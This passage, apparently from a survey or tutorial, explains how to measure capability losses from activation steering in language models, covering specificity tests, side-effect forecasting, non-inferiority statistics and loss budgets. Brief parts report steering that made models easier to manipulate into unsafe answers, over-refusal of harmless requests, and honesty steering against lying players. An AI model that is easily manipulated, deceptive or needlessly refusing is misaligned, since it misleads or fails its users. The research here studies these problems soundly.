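One way to tell the two apart is to use instructions that already involve the concept. A researcher who steers a model towards volcanoes could ask it to explain how they erupt. More material about volcanoes would not make that answer less relevant, so a drop in relevance would suggest something else had gone wrong. The researcher could also ask for something a program can check, such as a numbered list of exactly five stages, to test whether the model still follows detailed instructions.

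## Finding losses near the target and on unusual inputs

A steered model can do well on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following and still fail on a small class of inputs. Some are closely related to the target behaviour, such as a request to translate an insult when the model is steered towards politeness. Others are unusual in their language or form. General benchmarks contain few of either kind, so researchers have to test for these losses specifically.

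### How an average hides a concentrated loss

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 20 are about drug doses. Steering lowers accuracy on those 20 from 80% to 50% and leaves the others alone. The model loses 6 correct answers, so a 30-point loss on 2% of the items lowers the average by only 0.6 points:

change in average = share of items affected × loss on those items = 0.02 × 30 = 0.6

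Chance can easily hide a change of this size. If 50 other answers flip between right and wrong at random, they will typically move the total by about 7 answers in either direction. A benchmark ten times as large could show that the loss is real, but 0.6 points would still look negligible. A pharmacist who asks the model only about doses would experience the full 30-point loss. A separate test of 200 dose questions would make this loss obvious, because the steered model would get about 60 fewer right.

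Ablating a feature from a sparse autoencoder can concentrate the damage even more, because it changes nothing where the feature is inactive. If a feature is active in only 2 of 1,000 benchmark questions, ablating it can't lower the score by more than 0.2 points, even if both answers become wrong. This may partly explain why benchmark scores barely changed after feature ablation in the detoxification study, since features that respond to profanity are probably inactive on most exam questions.

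A fair test therefore needs inputs on which the feature is active. A researcher can run the unmodified model on a large, varied collection of text, record the feature's weight at each token, and pick passages where it is high, moderate and zero. For a profanity feature, the researcher might ask the model to translate angry film dialogue or explain where a swear word comes from. The feature should be active on both tasks, but the model should still be able to do them.

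Steering with a fixed vector changes the activations at every token it is applied to, and ablating a direction changes them slightly at nearly every token. Neither is ever inactive, as a feature can be, but the losses they cause can still occur mainly on a few kinds of input.

Whether a test finds side effects can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 2 7B with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They found no reliable difference on 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, but they did find one on about 10 of 50 groups that asked for a continuation, often about a particular person or thing. The altered model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or assigned people the wrong roles.

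The differences were mild and came from changing the weights, not from steering. But a test of steering can miss a loss for the same reason. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025), which predicts the side effects of such training by comparing activations on general text, similarly warns that general text may not reveal changes in specialized domains.

### Three kinds of specificity

An intervention is specific if it changes the target behaviour and nothing else. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide this into three properties:

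- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it keeps the abilities most closely related to the target.
- Robust specificity means that it keeps those related abilities on unusual or misleading inputs.

They reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight covered general specificity, five of them only by measuring the coherence of the text. Two covered control specificity, and none covered robust specificity.

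One of their two experiments steered models to rely on information in the prompt when it contradicts what they learned in training. For example, the prompt might state that the Duke Blue Devils won the 1994 college basketball championship and then ask who won it. The Arkansas Razorbacks actually won, but the steered model should answer Duke. This steering is useful when a prompt contains newer information than the training data.

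The control test uses the same question without the statement, and the model should answer Arkansas. In the robust test, the prompt contains a statement that the Kentucky Wildcats won in 1996, followed by the question about 1994. The statement is true but irrelevant, so the right answer is still Arkansas.

Steering made the models better at using updated information in the prompt, and they could still answer from memory when the prompt contained no statement. But they became substantially more likely to base their answers on an irrelevant statement. Testing only prompts with updated information or no statement would have made the steering look precise, even though part of its effect was to make the models repeat whatever name the prompt supplied.

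Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength to balance the target against the control ability, which makes the good control result less surprising. They didn't use the misleading prompts to choose it. Adding control examples to the data used to make the steering vectors didn't solve the problem either.

The other experiment steered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The five steering methods led the models to answer 4 to 32 percentage points more of these requests. Steering mostly preserved refusals of openly harmful requests but made all four models easier to manipulate into giving unsafe answers.

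The general checks revealed one clear failure. SSV, the learned fixed vector, lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 62% to 33% on MMLU and from 19% to 2% on GSM8K. Perplexity also rose from 3.8 to 16.0, so checking the text alone would have been enough to detect the failure.

Goyal and Daumé conclude that the other combinations of model and method largely preserved general ability, because none of the changes was statistically significant. That seems somewhat generous, since three of the changes were losses of 7 or 8 points on MMLU, which would matter to a user if a larger test confirmed them. The smallest model scored zero on GSM8K before steering because it didn't follow the required answer format, so its unchanged score can't show whether steering reduced its ability. With more lenient grading, the steered and unsteered versions did about equally well.

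### Forecasting which behaviours will change

Researchers could write control tests for many related abilities, so it would help to predict which ones steering is likely to affect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* tries to do this without steering the model.

The study first measured the side effects directly so that it could check the forecasts against them. It covered 67 behaviours, such as concision and thoroughness, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, 47 to 52 of the behaviours responded reliably to steering. For each of these, the study found the range of steering strengths at which the text stayed intact, then generated answers at five strengths within that range. A judge model rated every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The slope of the ratings against steering strength gave the size and sign of each side effect.

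The prompts came from six sets, including coding problems, questions about a document and complaints from upset users. This variety matters because a side effect shows up only on prompts that call for the affected behavior. For example, steering might make a model worse at comforting people, which coding problems wouldn't reveal.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a reliable side effect. The typical side effect moved the rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation: steering tended to make the model either more expansive, with more initiative and explanation, or more terse. Differences in answer length explained at most 19% of the side effects, so the pattern involved more than length.

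Many effects were not mutual. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs with reliable effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs.

Researchers often compare two steering directions to predict whether steering one behaviour will affect the other. Cosine similarity gives the same number whichever behaviour is steered, so when the two effects have opposite signs, it must get one of them wrong. This is one reason why similarity explained at most 23% of the pattern of side effects, and why low similarity is poor evidence that steering one behaviour will leave the other unchanged.

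The forecasting method treats the two behaviours differently. It needs a steering direction v for the behaviour to be steered and a probe r for the one that might change. The probe is a linear formula that estimates the judge's rating from the model's activations at a later layer. A matrix W, fitted to activations from ordinary unsteered text, predicts how a change at the steered layer will look by the time it reaches the later one. The forecast is

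predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

Suppose v = (1, 0), and W maps it to (0.5, −1) at the later layer. If r = (0.2, 0.6), the forecast is 0.5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.5, so steering should suppress the second behaviour. Comparing v with r directly would give 0.2 and predict the opposite.

Fitting the probes and the matrix took 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, while measuring the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered answers. For the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it predicted the sign correctly in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

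The method was less good at ranking side effects by size and direction together. For newly steered behaviours, its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured effects. This was higher than the 0.14 to 0.28 from cosine similarity, but well below the 0.83 or more between two measurements of the same side effects. The method was also worse at finding the largest effects regardless of sign than looking up which behaviours had usually changed most when other behaviours were steered.

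These forecasts are good enough to decide what to test first, but at least a fifth of the predicted signs were wrong, so a reassuring forecast can't replace a test. They also predict a judge's ratings of behaviour, so a forecast that the model will become less thorough isn't an estimate of how many of its answers will be wrong.

### A bias score that improves for the wrong reason

Sometimes the measure of the target behaviour misses a side effect. Raedler, Li and colleagues, in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), steered models to reduce social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. Aggregate measures did not show this difference.

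An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can complete a sentence in three ways, and steering changes their probabilities as follows:

| Completion | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Opposite of the stereotype | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Unrelated | 0.3 | 0 |

A bias score that compares only the first two completions falls from 0.4/0.7, or 57%, to 40%, even though the stereotyped completion is exactly as likely as before. The score falls because steering moved probability from the unrelated completion to the other one being compared. Reporting the three probabilities separately would show this.

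Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning makes a model's activations point in more similar directions, so that steering one behaviour also changes others. Whatever the cause, researchers who test a steering vector on a pretrained model should test it again on the fine-tuned version they plan to use.

### When conditional steering misfires

Conditional steering can still lower a model's general performance, though it should have fewer side effects because it changes only the activations that seem to need correcting. The set-target method that Herbster and colleagues used for honesty lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score by about 16 points because it also changed activations on a lot of ordinary text.

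The method uses a classifier to decide which tokens to steer. Herbster and colleagues trained it on answers to 50 scenarios in which the model either admitted or concealed its own mistake. The training data included no neutral text, but the classifier still has to put an exam question in one of its two classes.

The set-target method moves every token on the dishonest side to the same place, however slightly it crossed the boundary. Let ρ be the token's position along the honesty direction, m the boundary and s the target. The two conditional methods in the study add these amounts along that direction whenever ρ is below m:

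set target: s − ρ

reflection: 2α(m − ρ)

If m = 0 and s = 20, the set-target method moves a token at −0.1 by 20.1. Reflection with α = 4, the strength used for honesty, moves it by only 0.8. Neither method moves a token at +0.1. Reflection therefore changes tokens near the boundary much less, which probably explains why it lowered the MMLU score by only about 3 points.

The problem depended on both the behaviour and the model. Steering the same Llama model towards compassion with the set-target method lowered MMLU accuracy by only about 4 points. Even honesty steering preserved Qwen3.6 27B's capabilities. A good result with one model or behaviour is therefore weak evidence about another.

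Herbster and colleagues suggest that conditional methods could in principle stay on all the time without harming capability. This requires ordinary text to fall on the side of the boundary where the intervention stays off. Researchers can easily check this before steering by running ordinary prompts through the model and counting the tokens that would trigger the intervention. If half of them would, the steering is barely conditional.

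An overlooked loss can also make the intended effect look larger than it is. In a game where some players win by lying, Herbster and colleagues steered the liars towards honesty. The liars' opponents then won 95% of games with the set-target method and 80% with reflection, up from 49%. The researchers attribute the change to honesty rather than worse play because, they say, neither method measurably reduced capability. But the set-target method had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the extra wins may have come from liars playing badly, which makes the result for reflection more convincing.

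### Changing the language of the prompt

Yang and colleagues tested whether side effects grow when users write in another language. They chose each method's strength using English prompts and kept it fixed for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish versions of those prompts. They compared each steered answer with an unsteered answer in the same language, so a model's existing weakness in Korean, for example, doesn't count as damage from steering.

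The table gives some of their results for Gemma 2 2B, on scales from 0 to 2. HyperSteer uses a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept, and FLAS uses a second network to move the activations in several small steps. In each cell, the first number is for English and the second is the average for the other four languages.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
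|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| RePS | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.48, 0.82 | 0.17, 0.43 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79, 0.80 | 0.34, 0.72 | 0.16, 0.45 |
| Difference of means | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.06, 0.47 | 0.67, 0.57 | 0.15, 0.28 |

Steering with a simple difference of means expressed the concept equally well in the other languages, but the losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled. Checking only whether the steering still worked would have missed this increase.

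The loss in relevance grew for 11 of the 13 methods compared, and the loss in fluency grew for 9. Four of the 13 are prompting or training methods. The other nine edit activations, and each of the two losses grew for seven of them. Some increases were tiny, such as 0.001 in relevance loss for ordinary fine-tuning, so the counts make the pattern look a little more uniform than it is.

FLAS was one of the two methods whose loss in relevance shrank in the other languages, but its effect on the concept also fell by more than half. The loss may have shrunk because the steering had less effect overall. Comparing side effects alone would not show this, so a test on unusual inputs should also measure the target behaviour.

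The four-language average could also hide a serious loss in one language, so anyone who plans to use a steered model in Korean should look at the Korean results.

### Building the test set

A fixed list of behaviours to check, written before anyone sees the results, is a good starting point. *SteeringControl* (2025) takes this approach, steering one behaviour at a time and measuring a set of others that should stay the same. Forecasts of side effects can help researchers decide which behaviours to test with the most questions.

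The most informative near-target items are ones where the intervention is likely to act but the correct answer should not change. If the target behaviour is brevity, a request to name all eight planets is a good item, because a model that has become too brief might stop at five. A request for every step of a calculation is also good, and both are easy to grade.

Shifted items can come from the same questions. The researcher might translate them, put a page of irrelevant text before them, or ask them at the end of a long conversation. It's best to change one thing at a time, or a loss will be hard to explain. Both versions of the model should answer every item, because the change may make the question harder for the unsteered model too. For example:

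| Prompt | Unsteered accuracy | Steered accuracy | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Spanish | 80% | 66% | 14 points |

The steered model's accuracy was 22 points lower in Spanish than in English. The unsteered model's was 10 points lower, so steering reduced accuracy by 12 points more in Spanish than in English.

Each group of test items should be large enough to reveal a loss on its own, even if users rarely send such inputs. A set of 1,000 items that matches real usage might contain only 20 in Spanish, whereas five groups of 200 would test each kind of input adequately. Researchers should report each group's results separately, and can also calculate an overall average by weighting each group by how often users send that kind of input.

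Nobody will think to list every loss, so Pope and colleagues search for unlisted ones automatically. They group related prompts and collect answers from the original and altered models. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from each group and describes how the two models differ. A second language model is given this description and new answers, one at a time, and rates which of the two models each answer fits better. The description passes if these ratings reliably distinguish the two models' answers.

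This search found a side effect that would have been hard to guess. After Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in Llama 3 8B, some of them related to Albania, the model often described entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. Results on a standard test based on yes-or-no answers hardly changed. The search cost about $0.09 per description. Because it examines typical answers, it can miss rare failures. The differences it finds are not always losses, so the researcher still has to test suspicious ones using questions with known answers.

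Testing many groups produces false alarms. If a researcher tests 50 groups at the usual 5% significance level and steering has harmed none of them, about two or three will still show a significant change, for better or worse. Pope and colleagues use a correction intended to keep false findings to an average of 5% of those reported.

Even a real loss will tend to look larger than it is if the researcher noticed it because it was the largest of 50. Writing new questions for the suspicious groups and running both models on them once gives a less biased estimate, because the new answers did not affect which groups were chosen.

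## Setting a tolerated loss and testing against it

A steered model rarely scores exactly the same as the unsteered one, even on abilities that steering left intact. Researchers therefore need to decide how large a loss they will accept and then test whether the true loss is smaller. Many studies set no such limit and report only that the difference was not statistically significant.

### Why "not significant" is weak evidence

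A significance test assumes that steering changed nothing and checks whether the data contradict this. With few questions, the data rarely do, even when steering has caused a real loss. Suppose steering lowers a model's true accuracy by 5 points, and a researcher tests it on 50 questions. If about 10 of the answers change, at least 9 of those must go from right to wrong for the loss to be significant at the usual 5% level. This would happen only about 6% of the time.

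A smaller test is more likely to show "no significant loss", so *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns against treating that result as evidence that two methods are equivalent.

### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test assumes that steering reduces the model's performance too much unless the data rule that out. The method is common in medicine, where a gentler or cheaper treatment may be worth using if it is only slightly less effective. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia, with a tolerated difference of 8 percentage points. Steering is similar because its benefit is the target behaviour, and nobody expects it to improve arithmetic.

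Let Δ be the steered model's accuracy minus the unsteered model's, and ε the loss budget. The test compares two hypotheses:

H₀: Δ ≤ −ε (the loss is at least as large as the budget)

H₁: Δ > −ε (the loss is smaller than the budget)

The intervention passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for Δ is above −ε. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that this is the same as a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. An intervention whose true loss equals ε would pass about one time in 40. Some studies use a 90% interval, which raises that rate to one in 20, so studies should state which interval they used.

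The two kinds of test can disagree in either direction. Here are four possible results with a 3-point budget:

| 95% interval for the change, in points | Significant loss? | Passes the budget? |
|---|---|---|
| −6.0 to +2.0 | No | No |
| −2.0 to +1.0 | No | Yes |
| −2.4 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| −8.0 to −4.0 | Yes | No |

Researchers are most likely to misreport the first result as preserved capability, although the true loss could be 6 points. The third shows a real loss that is small enough to accept. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found differences of this kind in four of 12 models, whose scores in the two languages differed significantly but by at most 4.8 points, well within the study's 10-point margin. Only the fourth result shows that the loss exceeds the budget. Any other failure of a non-inferiority test leaves the question open.

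An equivalence test also sets a limit on gains. This can be useful because an unexpected gain may have an unwelcome cause. For example, Qwen 7B's MMLU score rose by 12.3 points, probably because of answer formatting.

### A worked example

Suppose both versions of a model answer the same 1,000 questions. Steering turns 60 right answers wrong and 35 wrong answers right, so accuracy falls by 2.5 points. With b for the first number, c for the second and N for the number of questions, the change and its standard error are

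Δ = (c − b) / N

SE = √( [ (b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)² ] / N )

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance formula. Here the standard error is √(0.0944 / 1,000), or 0.97 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from −4.4 to −0.6 points. The loss is real, since the interval excludes zero. The intervention passes if the tolerated loss is 5 points but fails if it is 3, because the actual loss could be smaller or larger than 3 points.

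This calculation is possible only because both versions answered the same questions. If the unsteered model had scored 70% and the steered one 67.5% on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the interval would run from −6.6 to +1.6. The intervention would then fail the 5-point budget too, and the loss would no longer be significant. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions, because it usually gives a narrower interval without requiring more data.

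### Reporting changed answers

With the same net loss, more changed answers give a wider interval:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | −2.5 | −3.5 to −1.5 |
| 60 | 35 | −2.5 | −4.4 to −0.6 |
| 160 | 135 | −2.5 | −5.9 to +0.9 |

A reader who sees only "−2.5 points" can't calculate the interval or tell how much the model's behaviour has changed. In the last row, steering spoiled 16% of all the answers. The two counts take up little space in a table, and they let readers test the result against their own tolerated loss.

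Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting changed answers for compressed models, but Kübler and colleagues object that answers also change when nobody has altered the model. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together, which can change an answer even without random sampling. With sampling, the changes can be frequent. In Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), two runs of the same unmodified model had the same outcome on only 31 of 40 hard maths and programming problems.

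A study should run the unsteered model twice and count how many answers change between the runs. If 8% of answers change between two unsteered runs and 9.5% change under steering, most of the changes under steering would probably have happened without it.

### How many items a budget requires

When the net change is small, the interval extends about 1.96√(p/N) on each side, where p is the share of answers that change and N is the number of items. If 20% of answers change, the interval is ±11 points with 64 items. If 10% change, it is ±1.6 points with 1,500 items.

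The second test is too small for a tolerated loss of 1 point. For a harmless intervention, the lower bound would be about −1.6 on average. The intervention would pass only if the steered model beat the unsteered one by more than 0.6 points through luck, which happens about 23% of the time. *CoVeR* (2026), which studies when a question-answering system should check its answers, reports a similar case, where one interval ran from −1.20 to +0.80, so the method passed a 2-point margin but not a 1-point one. The paper describes the failure as "a power statement rather than an observed loss".

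Rearranging a formula from Miller gives the number of items at which a harmless intervention passes 80% of the time:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p / ε²

| Share of answers that change | 1-point budget | 3-point budget | 5-point budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 440 | 160 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 870 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 1,740 | 630 |

Testing an intervention that causes a small but acceptable loss takes more items than testing one that causes no loss. If the true loss is 1 point and the tolerated loss is 3, the margin between them is only 2 points, and the number of items needed at a 10% change rate rises from 870 to about 2,000.

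The share of changed answers varies by task. In two compression settings that Dutta and colleagues tested, it was 2% to 4% on TriviaQA but 12% to 30% on GSM8K. If steering changes 20% of GSM8K answers, even the full test of 1,319 problems is too small for a tolerated loss of 3 points by this standard. A researcher can estimate the share with a short pilot run before choosing a test size.

Kübler and colleagues suggest removing items whose answers are unlikely to change to save money. They cut one benchmark almost in half and kept most of the items whose answers did change. But the same net loss is a larger percentage of a shorter benchmark. Losing 25 answers is 2.5 points on 1,000 items and 5 points on 500, so a tolerated loss set in points for the full benchmark no longer applies to the shortened one.

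### Choosing the budget

Researchers need to set the tolerated loss before they see the results. Otherwise, they can choose one that the intervention happens to meet. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that use software tools, shows how to report a late choice honestly. A reviewer suggested a margin of ±7 points after the main results were known, and all five intervals fell within it. *PRISM* still labels the analysis exploratory and says that nobody had independently established 7 points as negligible.

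A good limit on loss reflects how the loss would affect the people who use the model. A fall in accuracy from 98% to 95% more than doubles the errors, from 2 to 5 per 100 questions, while a fall of the same size from 33% to 30% raises them only from 67 to 70. Either fall might be acceptable when someone reviews every answer by hand, but too large when the answers are used to automate a decision.

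Some studies calculate the margin instead. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) sets its margin at half the improvement an established method achieved, unless random noise requires a wider one. By the same logic, if a company uses a model because it scores 10 points above a cheaper one, tolerating a loss of up to 5 points would preserve at least half of that advantage.

*Operon-S1* (2026) bases its margins on how much scores vary between repeated runs, and draws no conclusions about benchmarks that it ran only once. This avoids margins that are too small to test reliably. But it also allows larger losses on noisier benchmarks, where a loss is no less harmful. If a benchmark is too noisy to test the margin that users need, adding items is better than widening the margin.

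### From a usable range to a fixed setting

Steering is also harder to test because researchers usually try many strengths before choosing one. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure capability across strengths. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29, accuracy on MMLU was highest between −5 and 5, which Anthropic called a "sweet spot", and fell sharply beyond that range. Results were similar on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions.

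Anthropic chose the range from the shape of the accuracy curves and did not state how much loss it would tolerate. It estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question and acknowledged that the noise limited its ability to detect subtle effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal* (2024) summarized the work as reducing bias "at the expense of performance regressions". Both the range and this summary can be defended when nobody has said how large a regression matters.

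Raj adds a budget and a held-out test. He steered four models towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, and followed the same steps for each combination:

1. He built a steering direction at every layer from one part of the behaviour data.
2. He chose the layer on a second part, looking only at the behaviour. He scanned all layers at strengths −1 and 1, then tested nine neighbouring layers at strengths from −2 to 2 and kept the one with the largest combined effect in both directions.
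3. He chose the strength at that layer under a budget of 1, 3 or 5 points. A strength was allowed only if the lower confidence bound on the change stayed within the budget on MMLU, on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and on HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). He took the allowed strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if no other strength qualified.
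4. He froze the layer and strength.
5. He tested the frozen setting on new behaviour items and new benchmark items. It survived if the lower bound on the behavioural effect was above zero and all three benchmarks were still within the budget.

Raj never chose another setting after a failure. Doing so would have made the held-out items part of the selection. A setting whose true loss equals the budget has about a 2.5% chance of passing a test on one benchmark. With 20 such settings, the chance of at least one pass would be about 40% if the results were independent.

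| Budget | Nonzero settings chosen, out of 56 | Survived both held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The behavioural effects carried over to new items. Across all the nonzero settings, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the items used for selection and 0.124 on the new ones. With a tolerated loss of 1 point, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within that limit on the benchmarks.

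The other 15 settings may not have damaged the models, because the held-out tests were small enough that a harmless setting could often fail. The tests had 1,500 items each for MMLU and HellaSwag and 1,172 for ARC-Challenge. Assuming independent results, a setting that changed 2% of answers on each benchmark and caused no true loss would pass all three about 41% of the time, which is close to the observed rate. A harmless setting that changed 10% of answers would pass all three about 1% of the time.

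Raj also notes that the low survival rate may partly reflect conservative confidence bounds. Without the number of changed answers, we can't tell how many of the 15 failures were real losses. All 24 settings had passed on the selection items, but some probably did so partly by luck, which didn't carry over to new items. Confirming a 1-point budget would take several thousand items per benchmark unless very few answers changed.

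At 3 points, a harmless setting that changed 10% of answers would pass all three benchmarks about 82% of the time. In Raj's test, 44 of 55 (80%) passed. The 3-point budget left more room for error than the 1-point budget, so the improvement doesn't show that the stronger settings did less damage. At 5 points, harmless settings would almost always pass, so the remaining failures need another explanation. Some settings may have lost their effect on the behaviour. Others may have had real losses near the limit, since the procedure favours the strongest setting the budget allows.

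Choosing the layer on behaviour alone keeps the procedure simple, but it may miss a layer where steering works almost as well and harms the model's capabilities much less. The results also apply only to the protected benchmarks. At the settings that allowed a 3-point loss on those benchmarks, GSM8K scores fell by an average of 10 points.

### Testing several abilities at once

A claim that steering preserved every tested ability requires a pass on every benchmark. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because each added benchmark makes the claim harder to support, even when it is true. A harmless intervention with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Researchers can improve that chance by using larger tests, but dropping the failed benchmarks would bias the result.

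Researchers need to correct for multiple comparisons when they make separate claims about each benchmark or search many benchmarks for a loss, because false alarms accumulate. *CoVeR* uses the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-values, and *PRISM* widens its intervals from 90% to 98% to support five equivalence claims. The same caution applies to rankings. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models on one public leaderboard weren't significant after correction.

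Correcting for multiple comparisons makes each loss harder to detect, so finding no losses is not evidence that nothing was lost. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 4,848 question-model pairs before and after training and, with the correction, flagged 32 changes. The paper warns that the other comparisons don't prove equality, and it claims preservation only "within the resolution of this evaluation", which was about 2 to 3 percentage points for its overall measure.

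Pooling the benchmarks narrows the confidence interval but can hide a loss on one of them. Suppose an intervention causes a 6-point loss on 1,000 arithmetic problems, and a researcher adds 2,000 easy questions whose answers never change. The pooled loss is only 2 points, and the standard error falls to a third of what it was. The intervention might now pass a test with a tolerated loss of 3 points, even though it still loses 6 points on arithmetic.

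### Noise from sampling, related items and judges

When a model samples its answers, some of the measured change is random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Prediction noise was usually the larger of the two across many pairs of models and tests, so averaging several answers per question can make a test much more sensitive. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further answers would help less, because most of the remaining noise comes from having only 198 questions.

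Setting the sampling temperature to zero removes most of this randomness with less compute, but it also changes the model's behaviour. It can turn a 60% chance of answering a question correctly into 100%, and a 40% chance into zero. Miller advises against it unless the researcher wants to study the model at that temperature.

Related items contain less information than the same number of independent ones. MGSM has 250 maths problems in ten languages, or 2,500 items, and a model that fails a problem in Spanish will often fail it in German too. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Researchers need the same correction when they translate or rephrase their own questions to test unusual inputs.

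Standard intervals can also be too narrow on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that in simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. As an extreme example, if none of 40 answers changes in a paired test, the formula above gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that steering can't have done any harm. An intervention that spoiled 8.8% of answers would still leave all 40 unchanged about one time in 40. Resampling the 40 results doesn't help, because every resample also contains no changes. Exact or Bayesian methods are safer for groups this small.

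Judge models add an error that testing more items can't remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also allowed for the choice of judge and prompt. On a safety benchmark, using three judges and three prompt wordings cut the error by about half, at nine times the cost. The problem may be smaller for steering, because a judge's general severity cancels out when the same judge rates both the steered and unsteered versions, though a dislike of the steered style would still bias the comparison.

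Kaplan shows how to test a judge's ratings against a tolerated loss. For each prompt, the unmodified model answers twice and the altered model once, and a judge rates each answer from 1 to 7. The score is the altered answer's rating minus the average rating of the other two. Kaplan set a limit of 0.3 points in either direction before the test. The interval was about ±0.11 with 220 prompts and about ±0.3 with 40 prompts on one subject.

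As a check, the study compared two unmodified answers, which should differ by zero on average. They differed by −0.05, within the margin of error. The study also included altered models with known damage, to confirm that the judge could detect it. A steering study could do the same with a steering strength known to be harmful. It could also run the steering code at strength zero, where any measured loss beyond chance would point to a bug.

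Kaplan tested methods for making models cheaper to run, but the design suits any change meant to preserve quality. Storing the model's weights in 4 bits met the 0.3-point limit. Skipping some of the model's layers lost 0.7 points on English prose and 2.5 on multi-step maths, where correct solutions fell from 19 of 27 to 6. Each subject therefore needs its own limit and enough prompts to test it.

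## Comparing with prompting, random directions and other methods

A capability loss is hard to interpret without knowing how much the intervention changed the target behaviour. Steering at strength zero, for example, causes no loss because it does nothing. A method that loses 2 points of accuracy while barely changing the behaviour may be a worse choice than one that loses 3 points and changes it completely. An intervention can also stay within a loss budget and still reduce capability more than another way of getting the same effect, such as asking for the behaviour in the prompt.

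### Plotting cost against effect

Methods scale their steering vectors differently, so equal strengths don't produce equal effects. In this invented example, the effect is the rise in the share of answers that show the target behaviour, and the cost is the fall in accuracy, both in percentage points:

| Strength | Method A: effect | Method A: cost | Method B: effect | Method B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
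| 1 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 45 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 55 | 9 |

Method A reduces accuracy less than method B at every strength. But to produce an effect of 30 points, A needs strength 3 and reduces accuracy by 6 points, while B needs only strength 1 and reduces it by 2. Someone who compared the methods at equal strength would choose A and lose three times as much accuracy for the same effect.

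A better comparison tests each method across its whole range of strengths and plots the intended effect on the horizontal axis against the damage to the model on the vertical one. At any given effect, the method with the lower curve does less damage. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much effect the user needs. Sprejer and colleagues, who tested Auto Steer at only one strength, call for curves like these in future work.

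Researchers can also adjust the strengths until the methods have the same effect. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) matches methods by their average concept score. It also found that changing the length of the steered activation barely affected the target score but greatly affected perplexity at high strengths. Two versions of a method can therefore have similar target scores but very different perplexity.

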